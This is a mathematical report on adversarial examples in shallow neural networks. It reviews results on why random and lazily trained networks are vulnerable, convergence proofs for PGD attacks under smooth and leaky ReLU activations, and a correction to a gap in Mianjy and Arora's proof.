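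In their experiments, with one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 units, a single gradient step flipped the sign of the output in all 10,000 cases they tried. The required step size hardly depended on the number of inputs or units. The gradient of any loss that depends only on the signed score is parallel to the gradient of the output, so this step is also PGD's first step if the step size is right.

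### Other widths, activations and depths

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. Their result needed many small steps and required each layer to be much narrower than the one before, so a shallow network had to have far fewer hidden units than inputs. They also tested trained networks with 100 units per hidden layer on MNIST images scaled to length 28, and gradient descent found most adversarial examples within a distance of a few units.

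Bubeck and colleagues' ReLU theorem covers wide networks, with at least about d(log d)² units, but excludes widths exponential in d. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the restrictions on width, requiring only that the width m and input dimension d both grow without bound, and allowed almost any activation. They use Gaussian output weights and prove near-linearity only along the gradient direction, which is enough for a one-step attack. The proof works because f(x) depends on the hidden weights only through the m numbers w_r·x. The components of the weight vectors orthogonal to x remain independent of those numbers and account for nearly all of the gradient.

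Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that one step of order ‖x‖/√d still flips the output of deeper ReLU networks if the depth is fixed and the widths are not too unequal. The constant in their bound grows exponentially with depth. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because they also show that the output of a sufficiently deep random network can be almost constant, so that such a step cannot flip it.

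### Flipping a label and maximising a loss

On random networks, the convergence theorem and the one-step theorems apply at very different radii. In Deng and colleagues' setting, changing the label typically requires moving the input a distance of about 1. At a radius of 0.004, the output can change by only about 0.002, which is enough to change its sign in roughly 0.2% of random networks. In the rest, PGD finds the maximum, but the label stays the same.

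Maximizing the squared loss can move an input away from misclassification. If the label is +1 and the output is 3, raising the output to 3.5 increases the loss from 4 to 6.25 but takes the output further from changing sign. The logistic and reflected losses don't have this problem, because both always rise as the signed score falls.

A perturbation that flips the prediction need not come close to maximizing the loss. For smooth activations, however, Bubeck and colleagues' proof shows something their theorem doesn't state, that the gradient is almost constant in every direction, out to any distance much smaller than √d. A single step of length ν in the right direction therefore lowers the signed score almost as much as any perturbation in the ball. The proof also suggests that the tiny radius in Deng and colleagues' theorem comes largely from loose estimates. Deng and colleagues allow the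 network's curvature to be of order log m, while Bubeck and colleagues find that it is about 1/√d for weights on the same scale and widths below exponential.

### Weights that stay near their starting values

Very wide networks can learn while each hidden weight vector barely moves, which is called lazy training. Many guarantees for training wide networks depend on it. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that ReLU networks trained this way remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks, like networks with random weights.

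These proofs use inputs of length 1 and hidden weights with variance 1, so an input typically has to move about 1/√d to flip the sign of the output. A network counts as lazy if no weight vector has moved further than C/√m from its initial value, for some constant C. The m units together can then change the output by at most (1/√m) × m × C/√m = C, so the output stays of constant size. The gradient with respect to the input starts at a length of order √d. Moving the weight vectors changes it directly by at most C, and the roughly √m units that switch on or off change it by about √d/m^(1/4). Both changes are small compared with √d, so one gradient step still flips the sign.

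The result holds for all lazy weights at once, whatever algorithm produced them, including adversarial training. With high probability, every lazy network has a robust error of at least 90% at a radius of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues point out that this casts doubt on Gao and colleagues' 2019 guarantee for adversarial training, which assumes a robust network exists close to the starting weights.

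The theorem also requires a width between d^2.4 and about exp(d^0.24). If the constants were 1, no width would satisfy both bounds until d reached about 3 million. The evidence at ordinary sizes therefore comes from experiments. Wang and colleagues trained networks to tell MNIST zeros from ones. After standard training within the lazy limit, test error was below 1%, and the smallest one-step perturbation that flipped a label shrank in proportion to 1/√d, as predicted. This perturbation grew when they let the weights move further.

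Networks can keep part of their random initial weights even when nothing limits how far the weights move. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies data that lie in a low-dimensional subspace. Standard training changes each hidden weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs, so the component orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random initial value. The trained network has large gradients in those orthogonal directions, and small perturbations along them can change its output. Using smaller initial weights or penalising large weights reduces this vulnerability. Adversarial training could also change the weights in those directions, since perturbed inputs can leave the subspace.

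Wang and colleagues then trained networks adversarially with PGD, returning any weight vector that moved beyond the lazy limit to that limit. With 1,000 units and a limit of 10/√m, the networks withstood PGD at radii below about 5/√d, and robust accuracy dropped to zero just above that. At radius 0.2 with all 784 pixels, robust accuracy was zero under tight limits, but once the limit passed about 25/√m, the networks withstood every PGD attack. For 1,000 units, that limit is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length. The robustness under looser limits is compatible with the theorem, which allows longer perturbations as C grows. Wang and colleagues measured robustness only with PGD, so these accuracies are upper bounds.

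## Proofs for smooth activations and small perturbations

A random network is easy to attack because its gradient hardly changes near a typical input. This may not be true of a trained network, but if the activation is smooth, we can compute a bound on how fast the gradient changes for any given weights. When that bound is small compared with the gradient, repeated gradient steps converge to the worst perturbation in the whole ball.

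### The contraction argument

Let F(x′) = −y f(x′), the signed score with its sign reversed. Any loss that falls as the signed score rises has the same worst perturbation as F, so we can maximise F instead. Write g for the length of the gradient ∇F at the original input x. Let L, which stood for the loss earlier, now be a Lipschitz constant for the gradient, meaning that

‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖

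for all u and v in the ball of radius ν around x. Suppose ν is below g/(2L), and run this attack:

x_{t+1} = x + ν∇F(x_t)/‖∇F(x_t)‖

Each step moves a distance ν from x, in the direction of the gradient at the current point. PGD with a very large step size does nearly the same, because where the step starts then has little effect on where the projection lands.

The gradient is nonzero everywhere in the ball. It changes by at most νL between x and any point in the ball, so its length is at least g − νL, which is positive.

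Next, take two vectors a and b, both at least τ long. The nearest point to a in a ball of radius τ around the origin is τa/‖a‖, and likewise for b. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them, so

‖a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖/τ

Let a and b be the gradients at two allowed points u and v, with τ = g − νL. After one step of the attack, the distance between the two points is at most

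ν/(g − νL) × ‖∇F(u) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ νL/(g − νL) × ‖u − v‖

The factor νL/(g − νL) is below 1 exactly when ν is below g/(2L). Each step then multiplies the distance between any two points by at most this factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem therefore implies that the attack has exactly one fixed point and converges to it from any starting point.

That fixed point is the global maximum. F attains its maximum over the ball on the sphere, because its gradient is never zero. The gradient there must point straight out of the ball, since otherwise some small move within the ball would raise F. Any point on the sphere with such a gradient is a fixed point of the attack, and the attack has only one. The same reasoning applies to local maxima, so F has no other local maxima.

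The condition on ν cannot be weakened in general. For example, the function F(p, q) = p + L(q² − p²)/2 has g = 1 at the origin, and its maximum within radius ν of the origin is at (ν, 0) for every ν up to 1/(2L). For larger ν, (ν, 0) is still a fixed point but no longer a local maximum.

PGD with ordinary steps also reaches the global maximum if its step size is at most 1/L. Each step then raises F by at least L/2 times the squared distance moved, so the distance moved shrinks to zero, which can happen only where the gradient points straight outward. The logistic and reflected losses multiply the gradient of F by a factor below 1, which shortens the steps and can slow the attack but does not change where it ends.

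### Polyak's theorem and the shape of the ball

Polyak (2001), in *Convexity of Nonlinear Image of a Small Ball with Applications to Optimization*, proved this result for minimisation, with the same condition and the same factor. His main theorem concerns smooth maps with several outputs. If the derivative at the centre of a ball is onto (its values fill the whole output space), the image of the ball is convex for a small enough radius. This is because a linear map sends the ball to a set that curves outwards everywhere, and a slight departure from linearity leaves that set convex. Polyak intended the theorem for optimisation and control, and this report applies it to shallow networks.

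The argument needs a round ball. Polyak notes that his main theorem also holds for ellipsoids, but not in spaces where the ball lacks this curvature. The max-norm ball is a box with flat faces, and the conclusion fails for it at every radius. For example, on the square where |p| and |q| are at most ν, the function p + q² + νq has its global maximum at (ν, ν) and another local maximum at (ν, −ν). Gradient ascent with small steps ends at the lower maximum from a quarter of the starting points in the square. Uderzo (2017), in *An extension of the Polyak convexity principle with application to nonconvex optimization*, extended the main theorem to uniformly convex sets, but a box is not uniformly convex.

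Balashov, Polyak and Tremba (2019), in *Gradient Projection and Conditional Gradient Methods for Constrained Nonconvex Minimization*, give a test for the end of an attack. Suppose the attack stops at a point x* on the sphere where the gradient points straight out, which is what a first-order stationarity measure checks. Then every allowed x′ satisfies

F(x′) ≤ F(x*) − ½(‖∇F(x*)‖/ν − L)‖x′ − x*‖²

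So x* is a global maximum whenever the gradient there has norm at least νL. This condition always holds for radii below g/(2L), and it can hold for larger radii if the gradient grows towards the edge of the ball.

### The constant for a softplus network

The slope of softplus, log(1 + e^z), is 1/(1 + e^−z). This slope changes fastest at z = 0, at a rate of 1/4. Along a unit vector v, the second derivative of the network's output is

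a₁σ″(w₁·x)(w₁·v)² + … + a_mσ″(w_m·x)(w_m·v)²

Each |a_r| is κ and each σ″ is at most 1/4, so the absolute value of the sum is at most κ/4 times the sum of the (w_r·v)². That sum is at most ‖W‖², and therefore

L ≤ κ‖W‖²/4

For a network with m = 100 hidden units, κ = 0.1 and ‖W‖ = 5, and an input where g = 1, the bound gives L ≤ 0.625, so the argument covers every radius below 0.8. At ν = 0.2, the contraction factor is at most 0.125/0.875, or about 0.14. The worst point lies exactly 0.2 from x, so an attack that starts at x is within 0.029 of that point after one step and within about 0.00001 after five.

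Curvature can change the effect of a move of length ν by at most Lν²/2, which is 0.0125 here, while the linear effect νg is 0.2. The first step therefore flips the label if the signed score is below 0.1875, and no allowed perturbation flips it if the score is above 0.2125. Later steps can make a difference only for inputs with scores in between. Even at the largest radius the theorem covers, the effect of curvature is at most a quarter of the linear effect, so the theorem only applies where the network is fairly close to linear across the ball.

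### Large weights, ReLU and random weights

The bound on L grows with the square of the weights, while the gradient typically grows only in proportion to them. If training doubles the hidden weights in the example and g doubles too, the bound on L rises to 2.5 and the largest radius the argument covers falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The argument is consistent with the hardness results because a softplus network can closely approximate a clique network only with large weights, which make L large.

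ReLU has no such constant. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so two inputs on either side of a unit's hyperplane can be arbitrarily close and still have clearly different gradients. Leaky ReLU has the same problem unless α = 1.

For standard random weights, each weight vector has length about 1 and κ is 1/√m. Then ‖W‖² is about m, and the bound on L is about √m/4, which is 25 for 10,000 units. The gradient has length about 0.5, so the argument covers radii only up to 0.01, about a hundredth of the distance that typically flips a label.

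Most of this weakness comes from using ‖W‖, which adds up the squares of all the weights. The derivation still works with the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. For a random network with 784 inputs and 10,000 units, the squared spectral norm is about 21, while ‖W‖² is 10,000. Using the spectral norm lowers the bound on L to about 0.05 and raises the radius to about 4.8, more than enough to flip most labels. But once m is much larger than the number of inputs d, the bound on L grows like √m/(4d), and becomes too weak to cover typical flips when m passes roughly d². At such widths, the proof has to use the cancellation that random output signs produce. Training can destroy that cancellation, whereas the spectral norm is easy to recompute for any weights.

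Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, tighten the bound further by treating units with positive and negative output weights separately. Softplus is convex, so the positive units can only curve the output upwards and the negative units only downwards, and the bound on curvature in each direction depends on only one group. They also penalize a curvature bound in the training loss, and report that this greatly reduces the bound with little or no drop in accuracy.

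### Replacing the radius with a penalty

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, drop the fixed radius and charge the attack for distance instead. Write ℓ for the loss. The inner loop maximises

ℓ(x′) − (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖²

over all x′, where λ sets the price of moving. If L_ℓ is a Lipschitz constant for the loss's input gradient, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most L_ℓ in any direction. The penalty curves downwards at rate λ in every direction. When λ exceeds L_ℓ, the difference is strongly concave: it curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least λ − L_ℓ, and has a single maximum.

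Sinha and colleagues point out that gradient ascent then converges linearly, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. With step size 1/λ, the update simplifies to

x_{t+1} = x + ∇ℓ(x_t)/λ

and the factor is L_ℓ/λ, because two gradients differ by at most L_ℓ times the distance between their points. The single maximum also repairs the weight update, because Danskin's theorem then applies and two equally bad perturbations can no longer pull the weights in different directions.

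The choice of loss affects how large λ must be. The logistic loss is convex in the score, which adds at most a quarter of the squared gradient length to the curvature. With the reflected loss, which is concave in the score, λ only has to exceed the network's own constant L.

Sinha and colleagues replace ReLU with the exponential linear unit (ELU), which returns z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z. Its slope is continuous and changes at a rate of at most 1, which gives L ≤ κ‖W‖² for a shallow network. This is four times the softplus bound.

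### What the penalty gives up

A fixed λ does not fix the size of the perturbation. The maximising x′ lies at distance ‖∇ℓ(x′)‖/λ from x, so under the logistic loss a confidently classified input hardly moves. Training controls only the average cost of the perturbations over the data. It still yields a bound at any radius, since every x′ within ν of x satisfies

ℓ(x′) ≤ (the penalised maximum) + λν²/2

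For the logistic loss, if the right-hand side is below log 2, no perturbation of length ν flips the label. The bound is exact only if the penalised maximum lies at distance ν.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only small perturbations. Allowing larger ones requires lowering the penalty λ, and below L_ℓ the penalised problem may no longer be concave. In an MNIST experiment with a convolutional ELU network, the problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When Sinha and colleagues halved λ, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, and they describe their method at that setting as a heuristic like any other. Their networks resisted small perturbations at least as well as networks trained with PGD, but did worse against large ones.

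Even the 98% figure deserves some caution. They suggest checking concavity by computing second derivatives at each training point, but this doesn't guarantee concavity at the other points the ascent visits. Their theory also assumes one smoothness constant for all weights, and an ELU or softplus network has one only if its weights stay bounded. If the weights grow during training, a penalty that was large enough at the start may become too small.

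### Comparing the two routes

Both attacks move from x along the latest gradient. With a fixed radius, the move always has length ν. With a penalty, the move is the gradient divided by λ.

For a single input, the penalty can reach every point that the contraction argument covers. When the penalty is applied to F and ν is below g/(2L), the gradient at the worst point x* points straight out and is longer than νL. Setting λ = ‖∇F(x*)‖/ν then makes x* the penalised maximum too, and this λ is larger than L. In the worked example, λ is about 5, against a limit of 0.625. The penalty also works where the gradient at x is zero, which the contraction argument does not cover.

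The right λ varies from input to input and is unknown in advance, so Singla and Feizi search for it among the penalties that keep the problem convex. If the resulting point lies exactly at the chosen radius, it is provably the worst perturbation. They use a similar method to look for the closest adversarial example. They found it and proved it was the closest in 44% of cases for an MNIST network with one hidden layer, and in 23% and 20% for networks with two and three hidden layers.

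The contraction argument is the more direct of the two for adversarial training at a fixed Euclidean radius because it needs no search and gives the number of steps in advance. Neither argument covers the max norm. Sinha and colleagues explain that subtracting a squared max norm does not add downward curvature in every direction, and they use a heuristic instead.

### Choosing an activation

These proofs favour smoother activations, and Sinha and colleagues suggest preferring smooth networks when guarantees matter. Robust accuracy in practice does not simply rise with smoothness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained deep image classifiers with activations of adjustable sharpness, including

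(1/s) log(1 + e^(sz))

This activation is softplus at s = 1 and approaches ReLU as s grows, and its second derivative peaks at s/4. Across two architectures, two datasets and three training methods, robust accuracy was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, or s between 16 and 40. Ordinary softplus, with a peak of 0.25, is far too smooth by this measure. The experiments used only one training run per setting, and they used max-norm perturbations, a case neither proof covers.

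With the weights of the worked example, that range of s would raise the bound on L to between 10 and 25. If g stayed at 1, the contraction argument would then cover radii only up to 0.05 when the bound is 10 and 0.02 when it is 25. Training can also sharpen the activation in effect, since multiplying the hidden weights by s and dividing the output weights by s gives exactly the same result.

Yu and colleagues attribute the peak to a trade-off. Very smooth activations limit what the network can express, while very sharp ones increase the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. This curvature affects the outer loop. Their experiments do not measure whether the inner loop converges better with some activations than others.

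## A proof for leaky ReLU networks with arbitrary weights

Curvature bounds don't carry over to leaky ReLU, because its slope jumps at zero. Mianjy and Arora therefore prove something weaker than convergence to a maximum. They show that if some allowed point x* pushes the signed score well below zero, PGD finds a point that is nearly as good by a particular measure. The proof works for any hidden weights and any width. Most of the difficulty is in determining how far below zero x* must push the score.

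### The reflected loss

Mianjy and Arora's attack increases the reflected loss, −log(1 + e^z), instead of the logistic loss. Here z is again the signed score. Rotating the graph of the logistic loss by 180° about the origin gives the graph of the reflected loss.

They motivate the change with the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a misclassified input and 0 otherwise. An attacker wants to raise the 0-1 loss. The logistic loss is an upper bound on it (up to a constant factor), so raising the logistic loss need not raise the 0-1 loss. The reflected loss is a lower bound on the 0-1 loss.

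For a network with one output, both losses decrease as z increases, so the same perturbation maximizes both. Their input gradients also point in the same direction, opposite to the gradient of the score.

The gradients of the two losses differ only in length. The ordinary loss multiplies the gradient of the score by 1/(1 + e^z), and the reflected loss multiplies it by e^z/(1 + e^z). At z = 5 these factors are 0.0067 and 0.9933. If the score's gradient has length 1 and the step size and radius are both 0.1, PGD starting from z = 5 reaches the edge of the ball in two steps on the reflected loss and takes about 140 on the ordinary loss. At z = −5 the factors swap, so the reflected loss has the tiny gradient, but by then the attack has already flipped the label.

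Attacks that use only the signs of the gradient's entries, or that rescale every gradient to a fixed length, follow the same path under either loss except when the rounding failure that Croce and Hein demonstrated occurs. In single precision, this failure begins once z passes roughly 100, and the reflected loss avoids it because its factor rounds to 1. Their example, an image classifier with 81.3% clean accuracy, kept 78.9% accuracy under PGD on the ordinary loss but only 40.2% under their full set of attacks. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which leaves every predicted label unchanged, alone made PGD much more effective.

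### The theorem

Under the logistic model, a signed score of z gives the wrong class a probability of

P(z) = 1/(1 + e^z)

The reflected loss is log P(z), so the attack maximises the log-probability of the wrong class. P is also the size of the logistic loss's derivative. Mianjy and Arora measure the attack's success by P. They take this idea from Frei, Cao and Gu (2021), who point out in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width* that the negative derivative of a convex, decreasing loss is nonnegative and decreasing, so it can serve as a loss too. Every misclassified input has P of at least 1/2, so the share of misclassified inputs is at most twice the average of P.

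Let z* be the signed score at x*. The point x* is β-effective if z* ≤ −β‖W‖, which is the same as a score of at most −β once W has norm 1. The theorem assumes that

- x* is a β-effective point within distance ν of x,
- β ≥ 2ν(1 − α)κ√m,
- the step size η is at most 1/(κ²m‖W‖²).

Run PGD on the reflected loss for T steps from x, and let z_best be the lowest signed score among the points it visits. Then

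P(z*) ≤ 2P(z_best) + 4ν²/(ηT)

The wrong-class probability at x* is therefore at most twice the one PGD finds, plus an error that shrinks as the attack runs longer.

### Following the distance to x*

The proof follows the squared distance between the current point x_t and x*. Write z_t for the signed score at x_t and v_t for the gradient of that score in the input. It is easier to work with h(z) = log(1 + e^z), the reflected loss with its sign reversed, which the attack makes small. The slope of h at z_t is q_t = 1 − P(z_t), so PGD steps from x_t to x_t − ηq_t v_t and then projects onto the ball. Projection never moves a point further from another point in the ball, and expanding the square gives

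‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_t − x*‖² − 2ηq_t v_t·(x_t − x*) + η²q_t²‖v_t‖²

The last term accounts for overshooting. The gradient v_t has norm at most κ√m‖W‖, so the limit on η makes this term at most ηq_t². Since q_t ≤ 1 and 1 − P ≤ −log P, the term is also at most ηh(z_t).

For the middle term, recall that the gradient of a network without biases, multiplied by the input, gives back the output. So v_t·x_t = z_t. Define

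s_t = v_t·x*

This is the score x* would have if every hidden unit kept the slope it has at x_t. The middle term is then −2ηq_t(z_t − s_t). Because h is convex, its tangent at z_t lies below its graph, which means that q_t(z_t − s_t) ≥ h(z_t) − h(s_t). Putting the pieces together,

‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_t − x*‖² − ηh(z_t) + 2ηh(s_t)

The proof uses the reflected loss in this step because an attack on the ordinary loss would maximise a convex function of the score, and the tangent inequality would then bound the progress from above instead of from below.

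Ji and Telgarsky (2019) prove the same inequality for ordinary training in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, with the roles of weights and inputs exchanged. Their optimiser moves the weights towards a good set of weights, while PGD moves the input towards a good perturbation. The exchange works because the output of a ReLU network without biases is also the product of its hidden weights with its gradient with respect to those weights.

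Now add up the inequality over T steps. All the distances cancel except the first and the last. The first is at most ν, because the attack starts at the centre of the ball, and we can drop the last because its square is not negative. Dividing by ηT gives

average of h(z_t) ≤ ν²/(ηT) + 2 × (largest h(s_t))

The best visited point has a value of h no higher than the average, so it satisfies the same bound.

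### Units that switch between x_t and x*

The bound is useful only if s_t, like z*, is well below zero. Both are sums of the same terms y a_r(w_r·x*), each multiplied by the slope of unit r, which is taken at x* for z* and at x_t for s_t. The sums can therefore differ only in the terms for units that are on at one of these points and off at the other.

For such a unit, the slopes differ by 1 − α. Its input w_r·x also crosses zero somewhere between x_t and x*, so |w_r·x*| cannot exceed the total change in the input, which is at most ‖w_r‖‖x_t − x*‖. Adding up these units and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

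s_t ≤ z* + (1 − α)κ√m‖W‖ ‖x_t − x*‖

If x_t is within ν of x*, the condition on β makes the second term at most β‖W‖/2. That is no more than half the size of z*, and so

s_t ≤ z*/2

In other words, x* still looks like an attack from x_t, although perhaps only half as strong a one.

The two-unit network from the first section shows how PGD can fail without the condition on β. With α = 0.1 and radius 0.9, PGD got stuck at (0, 0.1), while the worst point was at about (0.570, 0.303) with a score of −0.179. At the stuck point both units are off and the gradient of the score is (0, 0.2), so s_t = 0.2 × 0.303 = +0.061 at the worst point. Because this value is positive, the gradient at the stuck point does not indicate that the worst point would flip the label. The theorem does not cover this case because it would need a score of −4.6 or lower somewhere in the disc.

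### A gap in the printed proof

Mianjy and Arora's appendix bounds ‖x_t − x*‖ by ν at every step. But ν is the distance from each of these points to x, and two points on opposite sides of the ball are 2ν apart. A bound of 2ν would be correct, but it would double the required β to 4ν(1 − α)κ√m.

The theorem is nevertheless true as stated, because the distance inequality itself keeps x_t close enough. At the start, x_t = x, and the distance to x* is at most ν. Suppose it is still at most ν at step t. Then s_t ≤ z*/2, and the inequality becomes

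‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_t − x*‖² − η[h(z_t) − 2h(z*/2)]

If h(z_t) is greater than 2h(z*/2), the bracket is positive and the next point is closer to x*, so its distance is also at most ν. Otherwise, the attack has already reached its target. Later points may then move away from x*, but the attack still succeeds because it returns the best point it has visited.

So either some visited point meets the target, or all T points stay within ν of x* and the averaging argument is valid. In both cases

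h(z_best) ≤ 2h(z*/2) + ν²/(ηT)

Ji and Telgarsky handle a similar circularity with a proof by contradiction. Their bound holds only while the weights stay near their initial values, and they use the bound to prove that the weights stay there.

The appendix also has two misprints that do not affect the result. The bound on the slope of the reflected loss should be the minimum of 1 and h, not the maximum, and the sum written over the units that do not switch should be over those that do.

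### Back to probabilities

Since h = −log P, the last inequality is equivalent to

P(z_best) ≥ e^−E × P(z*/2)²

where E = ν²/(ηT). Write r for e^(z*/2), so that P(z*/2)² = 1/(1 + r)² and P(z*) = 1/(1 + r²). Because (1 + r)² is never more than 2(1 + r²), the first of these is at least half the second, and therefore

P(z*) ≤ 2e^E × P(z_best)

For E up to 1, Mianjy and Arora replace e^E by 1 + 2E, which gives the stated bound with error term 4E. For larger E, the bound holds trivially because 4E exceeds any probability.

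The factor of 4 is unnecessary. Moving e^E to the other side gives 2P(z_best) ≥ e^−E × P(z*). Since e^−E is at least 1 − E, the right-hand side is at least P(z*) − E. The error term can therefore be ν²/(ηT), which reduces the number of steps needed for a given error by a factor of four.

### The number of steps

With the largest allowed step size, the stated error term is 4ν²κ²m‖W‖²/T. Mianjy and Arora suggest κ = 1/√m, which cancels the width m. At radius ν = 0.1, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes 4‖W‖² steps, which is 16 steps when ‖W‖ = 2 and 1,600 when ‖W‖ = 20. With the sharper error term, these become 4 and 400. Below the theorem, Mianjy and Arora say the number of steps is of order β²/ε for a target error ε. This omits the factor ‖W‖², although they acknowledge later that the number of steps grows with it.

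The case that needs less computation does so partly because the theorem's bound is trivial there. With ‖W‖ = 2 and κ = 1/√m, moving an input by 0.1 changes its score by at most 0.2. Any correctly classified input that an attack can flip therefore has a score below 0.2, and a wrong-class probability above 0.45, before the attack begins. No point in the ball can have a wrong-class probability above 0.55, which is less than twice 0.45, so the unperturbed input already satisfies the bound.

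At ‖W‖ = 20 the score can change by 2, and the bound no longer holds automatically. An input with a score of 0.3 still satisfies it without any perturbation, because the wrong-class probability is 0.43 there and 0.85 at a score of −1.7, which is less than twice as large. The attack has to make progress only for inputs with somewhat higher scores. For example, if the score is 1 at the input and −1 at x*, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, and the attack has to find a point with a probability of about 0.37.

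### From probabilities to labels

A probability of 0.37 does not flip the label, because a flip requires a probability above 1/2. The theorem never guarantees a flip because of the factor of 2. Even if the wrong class has probability 1 at x*, the theorem only guarantees it a probability of 1/2 minus half the error term at the point PGD finds.

The earlier inequality in terms of h is stronger. The label flips when h(z_best) is below log 2, and with enough steps the inequality ensures this whenever z* is below −1.77. Multiplying W by a constant can always bring z* below −1.77 without changing any label or the condition on β, but the number of steps needed grows with the square of the constant.

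For example, suppose the two-unit network has the same weights but α = 0.8, x = (0, 0.2) and ν = 0.5. The score is 0.32 at x and −0.6 at the worst point, (0, −0.3). Since ‖W‖ = 2, the worst point is β-effective for β = 0.3, just above the required 0.283. PGD with the largest allowed step size, 1/8, flips the label on its second step. The theorem's bound doesn't guarantee this flip, because it already holds at x, where the wrong-class probability is 0.42, compared with 0.65 at the worst point. Multiplying the hidden weights by 10 moves the score at the worst point to −6, and the bound then guarantees a flip within 336 steps.

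A different choice of step gives a flip more directly. Suppose PGD takes steps of fixed length c straight against the gradient of the score, whatever the gradient's length. The distance inequality becomes

‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_t − x*‖² − 2c(z_t − s_t)/‖v_t‖ + c²

Until the label flips, z_t is at least zero. As long as x_t is within ν of x*, s_t is at most −β‖W‖/2. The gradient is no longer than κ√m‖W‖, so (z_t − s_t)/‖v_t‖ is at least β/(2κ√m), which the condition on β makes at least ν(1 − α). With c = ν(1 − α), each step therefore reduces the squared distance by at least ν²(1 − α)². The distance stays within ν, as the argument requires. The squared distance starts at ν² or less and cannot become negative, so the attack flips the label within

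1/(1 − α)² steps

This is 25 steps at α = 0.8 and 100 at α = 0.9, regardless of the weights, width or radius. In the variant above, where c = 0.1, the attack takes three steps.

This argument does not involve a loss, so it also covers the ordinary logistic loss, provided the attack rescales its gradients. Mianjy and Arora present the reflected loss as the change that lets them prove convergence. Their proof with raw gradient steps does need it, but rescaling the gradient would also work. The step count is small partly because the condition on β is so strict that no correctly classified input can meet it when α is 1/2 or less.

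### What each assumption does

Without biases, v_t·x_t = z_t, but the proof does not need this identity. A hidden bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The attack cannot change that input, so it cancels from every difference between x_t and x*, and the same inequalities follow. The only change is to the definition of β-effective, which must directly require a score of at most −β‖W‖, because scaling W alone no longer scales the score.

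Fixing the output weights at +κ or −κ only simplifies the formulas. With other output weights, the square root of the sum of their squares replaces κ√m. Unlike in Deng and colleagues' theorem, the signs do not have to be random. Frei and colleagues use the same network with fixed output weights and describe fixing them as common in theoretical work. Fixing them matters more for the outer loop, because if training changed the output weights, the β that the theorem requires would change too.

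The radius of the Euclidean ball bounds the starting distance from x*, and Euclidean projection keeps that distance from growing. Projection onto any closed convex set has this property, so the proof, unlike that of Polyak's theorem, does not need the ball to be round. It therefore also covers a max-norm box, if the attack uses raw gradient steps and Euclidean projection. The corner of a box with d inputs is ν√d from its centre, so ν√d replaces ν throughout. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this makes the required β 28 times larger and the number of steps 784 times larger. The proof does not cover the sign steps that people normally use with the max norm, because it depends on the dot product of x_t − x* with the gradient itself. Mianjy and Arora leave such attacks to future work.

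The attack must return the best point it visited because the proof bounds only an average over the visited points. The last point could be worse than that average. Keeping the best point adds almost no computation, since the attack already evaluates the network at every step.

Starting at x also matters, because a random point in the ball may be almost 2ν from x*, which would double the required β and quadruple the number of steps. In the original two-unit example, a random start usually kept the attack from failing. The theorem's bound doesn't reflect this benefit because it has to hold even for the worst starting point.

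The slope α controls how much a unit's contribution can change when it switches. At α = 1 the network is linear, so switching has no effect, s_t equals z* exactly, and any β above zero is enough.

### The claim to be first

Mianjy and Arora say that, to their knowledge, their convergence guarantee for PGD attacks on two-layer leaky ReLU networks is the first of its kind. Three years earlier, Deng and colleagues had called their own work the first convergence analysis of such attacks, and Mianjy and Arora do not cite it. The two claims are compatible if the later one refers only to leaky ReLU networks, but it would be wrong as a claim about PGD on shallow networks in general.

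Both theorems are about PGD, and they have little else in common. Deng and colleagues prove that it converges to a local maximum, but only for softplus networks with random weights and a tiny radius. Mianjy and Arora allow any hidden weights, including trained ones, but compare PGD only with a strong attack that they assume exists.

Mianjy and Arora contrast their result mainly with earlier proofs about the whole of adversarial training, which they say assume access to optimal perturbations. This is not quite accurate for Gao and colleagues' *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019). Its main convergence theorem allows any attack in the inner loop but guarantees a low loss only against that attack, so the guarantee is weak if the attack is weak. The theorem doesn't establish how close PGD comes to the best perturbation, which is the question Mianjy and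 Arora's theorem addresses.

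## How much robustness the leaky ReLU bound certifies

Mianjy and Arora's theorem shows that PGD can be made to flip the label, but only on inputs that have a β-effective attack with β at least 2ν(1 − α)κ√m. This condition excludes many vulnerable inputs. At α = 0.75, it excludes every input whose smallest label-flipping perturbation is larger than half the radius. The calculations that follow use Mianjy and Arora's definitions but do not appear in their paper.

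### Flipping the label

The theorem's final bound never guarantees a flip, but the sharper inequality before it in the proof can:

log(1 + e^z_best) ≤ 2 log(1 + e^(z*/2)) + ν²/(ηT)

With enough steps, PGD is certain to flip the prediction if z* is below 2 log(√2 − 1), or about −1.763. At z* = −4, the wrong class has probability 0.98 at x*. The final bound then guarantees that PGD finds a point where the wrong class has probability at least 0.49, and the earlier inequality guarantees at least 0.78.

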